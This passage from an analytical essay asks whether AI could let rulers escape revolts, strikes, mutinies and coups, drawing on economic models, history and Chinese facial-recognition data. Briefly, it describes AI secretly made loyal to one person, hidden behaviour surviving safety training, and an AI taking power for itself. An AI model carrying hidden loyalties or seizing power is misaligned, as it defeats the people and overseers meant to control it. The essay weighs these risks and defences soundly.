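In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites extended the vote, rulers share money or power only when they fear revolt. In the earlier example, a revolt was worth 30 to the poor, and the rich could transfer at most 10 a year. If automated policing made revolts so likely to fail that one was worth only 5, the rich could prevent a revolt with a single payment of 5, and the poor could not force them to grant the vote. If a revolt was worth nothing, the rich would not need to pay at all.

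Rulers can also combine payments with force. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) gives the example of Otto von Bismarck, who introduced social insurance for German workers in the 1880s while banning the activities of the socialist party competing for their support.

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, work out which of the two a government serving only the owners of capital would choose. In their model, workers decide whether to join a revolt, which succeeds if enough of them do. A worker who joins gives up her wage, *w*. If the revolt succeeds, she gains in proportion to π, the owners' income per worker. Leaving out other costs of revolt, the owners keep control with probability

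*w* / (βπ)

where β measures how rewarding a successful revolt is. Automation raises the owners' income relative to wages, so it makes revolt more likely. Individual companies ignore this risk when they automate, because each has only a tiny effect on it.

Suppose the government can do nothing except limit automation. The owners' expected income per worker is the probability of keeping control multiplied by π, which comes to *w*/β. Their own income cancels out, so fear of revolt leads them to choose the amount of automation that maximises wages. This fits a story about the Roman emperor Vespasian, who is supposed to have rewarded an engineer for a cheaper way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, saying "you must let me feed my poor commons".

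The owners no longer have this reason to protect wages once they can pay for repression. In the model, repression costs a fixed share of output, whereas transfers cost more as wages fall. Suppose output is 100, repression costs 20, and workers will stay quiet if they have 50 between them. If they earn 45, a transfer of 5 is enough, and the owners have no reason to repress them. If automation reduces wages to 10, the transfer would have to be 40, so repression is cheaper. The owners then automate beyond the point that maximises output, because they gain more from a larger share than they lose from a smaller total.

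Acemoglu and colleagues find that as capital accumulates, such a government eventually chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. Starting from a democracy doesn't prevent this, because more capital also gives its owners more reason to support a coup.

In the model, a stronger threat of revolt also makes repression more attractive. That is hard to reconcile with Eibl and Hertog's finding that rulers of oil states who feared overthrow built more schools, though Oman's sultan also spent heavily on his army. Mexico's government used force against miners who protested because they feared that machines would replace them, while American officials settled the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate the miners. The model shows that automation could make repression worthwhile, but whether it actually would depends partly on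 assumptions that may be wrong, especially that the state serves owners alone and that owners agree with each other.

### How people got rid of rulers in the past

In August 1980, strikes that spread from the Gdańsk shipyard made Poland's Communist government accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government later banned it, but new strikes in 1988 helped persuade ministers to negotiate, and Solidarity won the partly free election of 1989. Even an oil state can be vulnerable to strikes. Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's exports in late 1978, and the Shah fled in January 1979.

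Rulers have also fallen because soldiers refused to obey. Troops in Petrograd mutinied in 1917 after being ordered to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. In the Philippines in 1986, Ferdinand Marcos left the country three days after his defence minister and a senior general broke with him. He had sent tanks against the two men, but crowds blocked the way and the crews refused to drive over people.

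Some governments have ended even though their people had no legal way to remove them. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections in 1977. The Khmer Rouge lost power because Vietnam invaded Cambodia. These changes did not always make people free. Vietnam chose Cambodia's next government, and Iranians overthrew the shah in 1979 but soon had another ruler they couldn't vote out.

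80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove most of these ways of regaining lost power. If machines did all the economic and military work, rulers could ignore strikes and put down uprisings. A government run by AI could keep following a dictator's wishes after he died. If one country became far stronger than all the others, no foreign army could remove its rulers.

80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which draws largely on research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), makes the same point as Kulveit and colleagues about soldiers refusing orders, and applies it to coups. People planning a coup today need many soldiers to join them or at least stay out of the way, but someone who controlled enough military AI would not need their cooperation. A government might hand over that control openly by having the systems trained to obey its leader rather than the law, or a developer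 might secretly make them loyal to one person. Researchers at Anthropic have shown that a model can keep hidden behaviour through later safety training, although they weren't studying loyalty to a person.

AI could also make splits among the powerful less dangerous to a ruler. Marcos needed a defence minister and generals, who could turn against him. A ruler who used AI might need fewer such people to run an army and a government, so fewer could rebel.

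Most of these arguments depend on AI being able to do nearly everything, including maintaining its own weapons and power stations. Until it can, technicians could refuse to work, and armies would still need people. The argument about soldiers depends on the least automation, because a ruler could put down a protest in the capital without replacing a whole army.

AI could also make the refusal of unlawful orders more reliable. A conscript may obey an unlawful order because his officer could have him shot. If a military AI had been trained to obey the law, nobody could frighten it into firing on a crowd. Whether AI provides this protection depends largely on who trains these systems and whether outsiders can check the result. 80,000 Hours recommends inspecting AI systems for hidden loyalties and requiring several independent people to authorise extreme military actions.

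### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence so far on AI and unrest comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues gathered news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

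Local police bought more of this AI in the three months after unrest. Police forces that bought it went on to hire fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small sign of the change that 80,000 Hours expects, since hiring fewer officers leaves fewer people who could refuse an order.

It is harder to find out whether the technology reduces unrest, because the places that buy the most of it are often the ones with the most protests. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using local weather, which affects whether people in a city protest when there are protests elsewhere in China. They tested whether weather that usually makes protests more likely had less effect where the police had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI.

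A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by half or more where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of signing a first security contract after local unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 percent. Many of these were for commercial customers. Such companies were also more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contracts came from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. In this case, the demand for political control funded some innovation, although political scientists have often thought that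 autocracy holds innovation back.

The weather was random, but the amount of AI each city had was not, so other differences between cities could explain part of the effect on protests. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Newspapers may miss protests that censors want to hide, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and they mostly studied local disputes, not attempts to overthrow the government.

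Facial recognition only weakened the effect of the weather on unrest, and did not prevent unrest altogether. In November 2022, after China had spent years buying such technology, people in many of its cities protested at once against Covid lockdowns. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though probably only partly because of the protests, since the virus was already spreading out of control.

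### How long a government could last

If a government has the same chance *p* of losing power every year, it lasts 1/*p* years on average. This is only an illustration, as nobody knows the real chances.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Average duration | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 13% |
| 0.4% | 250 years | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |

Suppose a government has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, with strikes, mutinies, splits among the powerful, rulers' deaths and foreign rivals each contributing 0.4 percentage points. If AI removed four of these checks and left the fifth unchanged, the government would last 250 years on average instead of 50. The remaining check would keep that average from reaching 1,000 years unless AI weakened it too, by three-quarters.

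A government that does the same amount of harm or good each year does more in total the longer it lasts, so durability isn't bad in itself. But Jones and Olken found that growth under autocrats depends heavily on who the autocrat is. If nobody can remove the first rulers to control advanced AI, they will stay in power even if they govern badly.

### Reasons to think secure power could be benign

Autocrats silence and torture people largely because they are afraid of losing power. 80,000 Hours points out that a ruler who was certain to keep power would have no rational reason to do either. He would also have little reason to be stingy. By Scott Alexander's arithmetic, 1 percent of a vastly larger economy would keep people as well off as they are now, so a ruler would only need to be slightly kind to pay that much.

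This argument has some force, because most people are at least slightly kind when kindness requires almost no sacrifice. But fear also led many oil rulers to share their money. Complete security would remove a reason to torture people and a reason to feed them, so both would depend on the ruler's character. Some rulers have persecuted people out of hatred or religious conviction, even though it harmed their own interests. The ruler would also have to become secure first, and until then he would have a strong reason to crush opponents who might still stop him.

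We can't say much in advance about the character of someone who seized power. He might have done so reluctantly because rivals were racing to build unsafe AI. 80,000 Hours thinks it more likely that people willing to seize power would have other bad traits.

Concentrated power might also make AI safer. A developer with no competitors could spend longer on safety. If only one organisation had the most dangerous AI, fewer people could use it to make biological weapons, and if one country held all the power, the great powers could not go to war with each other. This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks these dangers could kill most of humanity. But even if it justifies concentrating power, the harms of doing so still matter.

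It also deals more with a world where one group has already won than with how that group would get there. If people expect the winner to control everything, they have more reason to race and to take risks. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and Soviet leaders responded by building their own as fast as they could. A comment under the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* also objects that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the job and could not easily use other people to control it, so an AI with aims of its own could take power for itself.

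Existing institutions might prevent any of this. Mature democracies almost never have coups. Voters, courts and journalists would resist losing their influence. Most powerful people would resist too, since nearly all of them would lose out if one small group took control. Someone planning a coup might also hesitate to rely on AI that could act against them.

People who can't defend themselves sometimes keep their rights for a long time. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent, but stronger countries have always been ready to object to an invasion. Similarly, people without leverage might keep their rights if several powerful groups continued to check each other, but they would be much less safe if only one was left. 80,000 Hours also worries that AI could change things so quickly that elections every few years would come too late to have much influence.

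### Resistance before power is lost

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people are unlikely to let that happen, and that the account includes many processes that reinforce each other but none that counteract them. He compares fear of AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If enough people expect AI to take their jobs and influence, they may cause a political upheaval before that happens.

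People do often resist. The labourers in the Captain Swing riots had no vote, and British courts hanged 19 people and transported almost 500 to Australia. Yet the riots made many farmers slow to bring back their threshing machines, and alarm over the riots probably helped the first Reform Act to pass.

But those farmers needed labourers for the next harvest, and anyone with a match could burn their hayricks. Kulveit and colleagues can accept that people will object. They need to assume only that objections will matter less as companies and governments come to need people less. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to fight while they still have leverage, but less reason to expect them to win, or to regain their power if they lose.

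Resistance can also encourage employers to automate. When skilled cotton spinners went on strike in the 1820s, mill owners near Manchester asked the engineer Richard Roberts to invent a machine that could spin without skilled workers. He patented one in 1825, but the machines still needed experienced men to look after them, and by the end of the century those men had one of the strongest unions in Britain.
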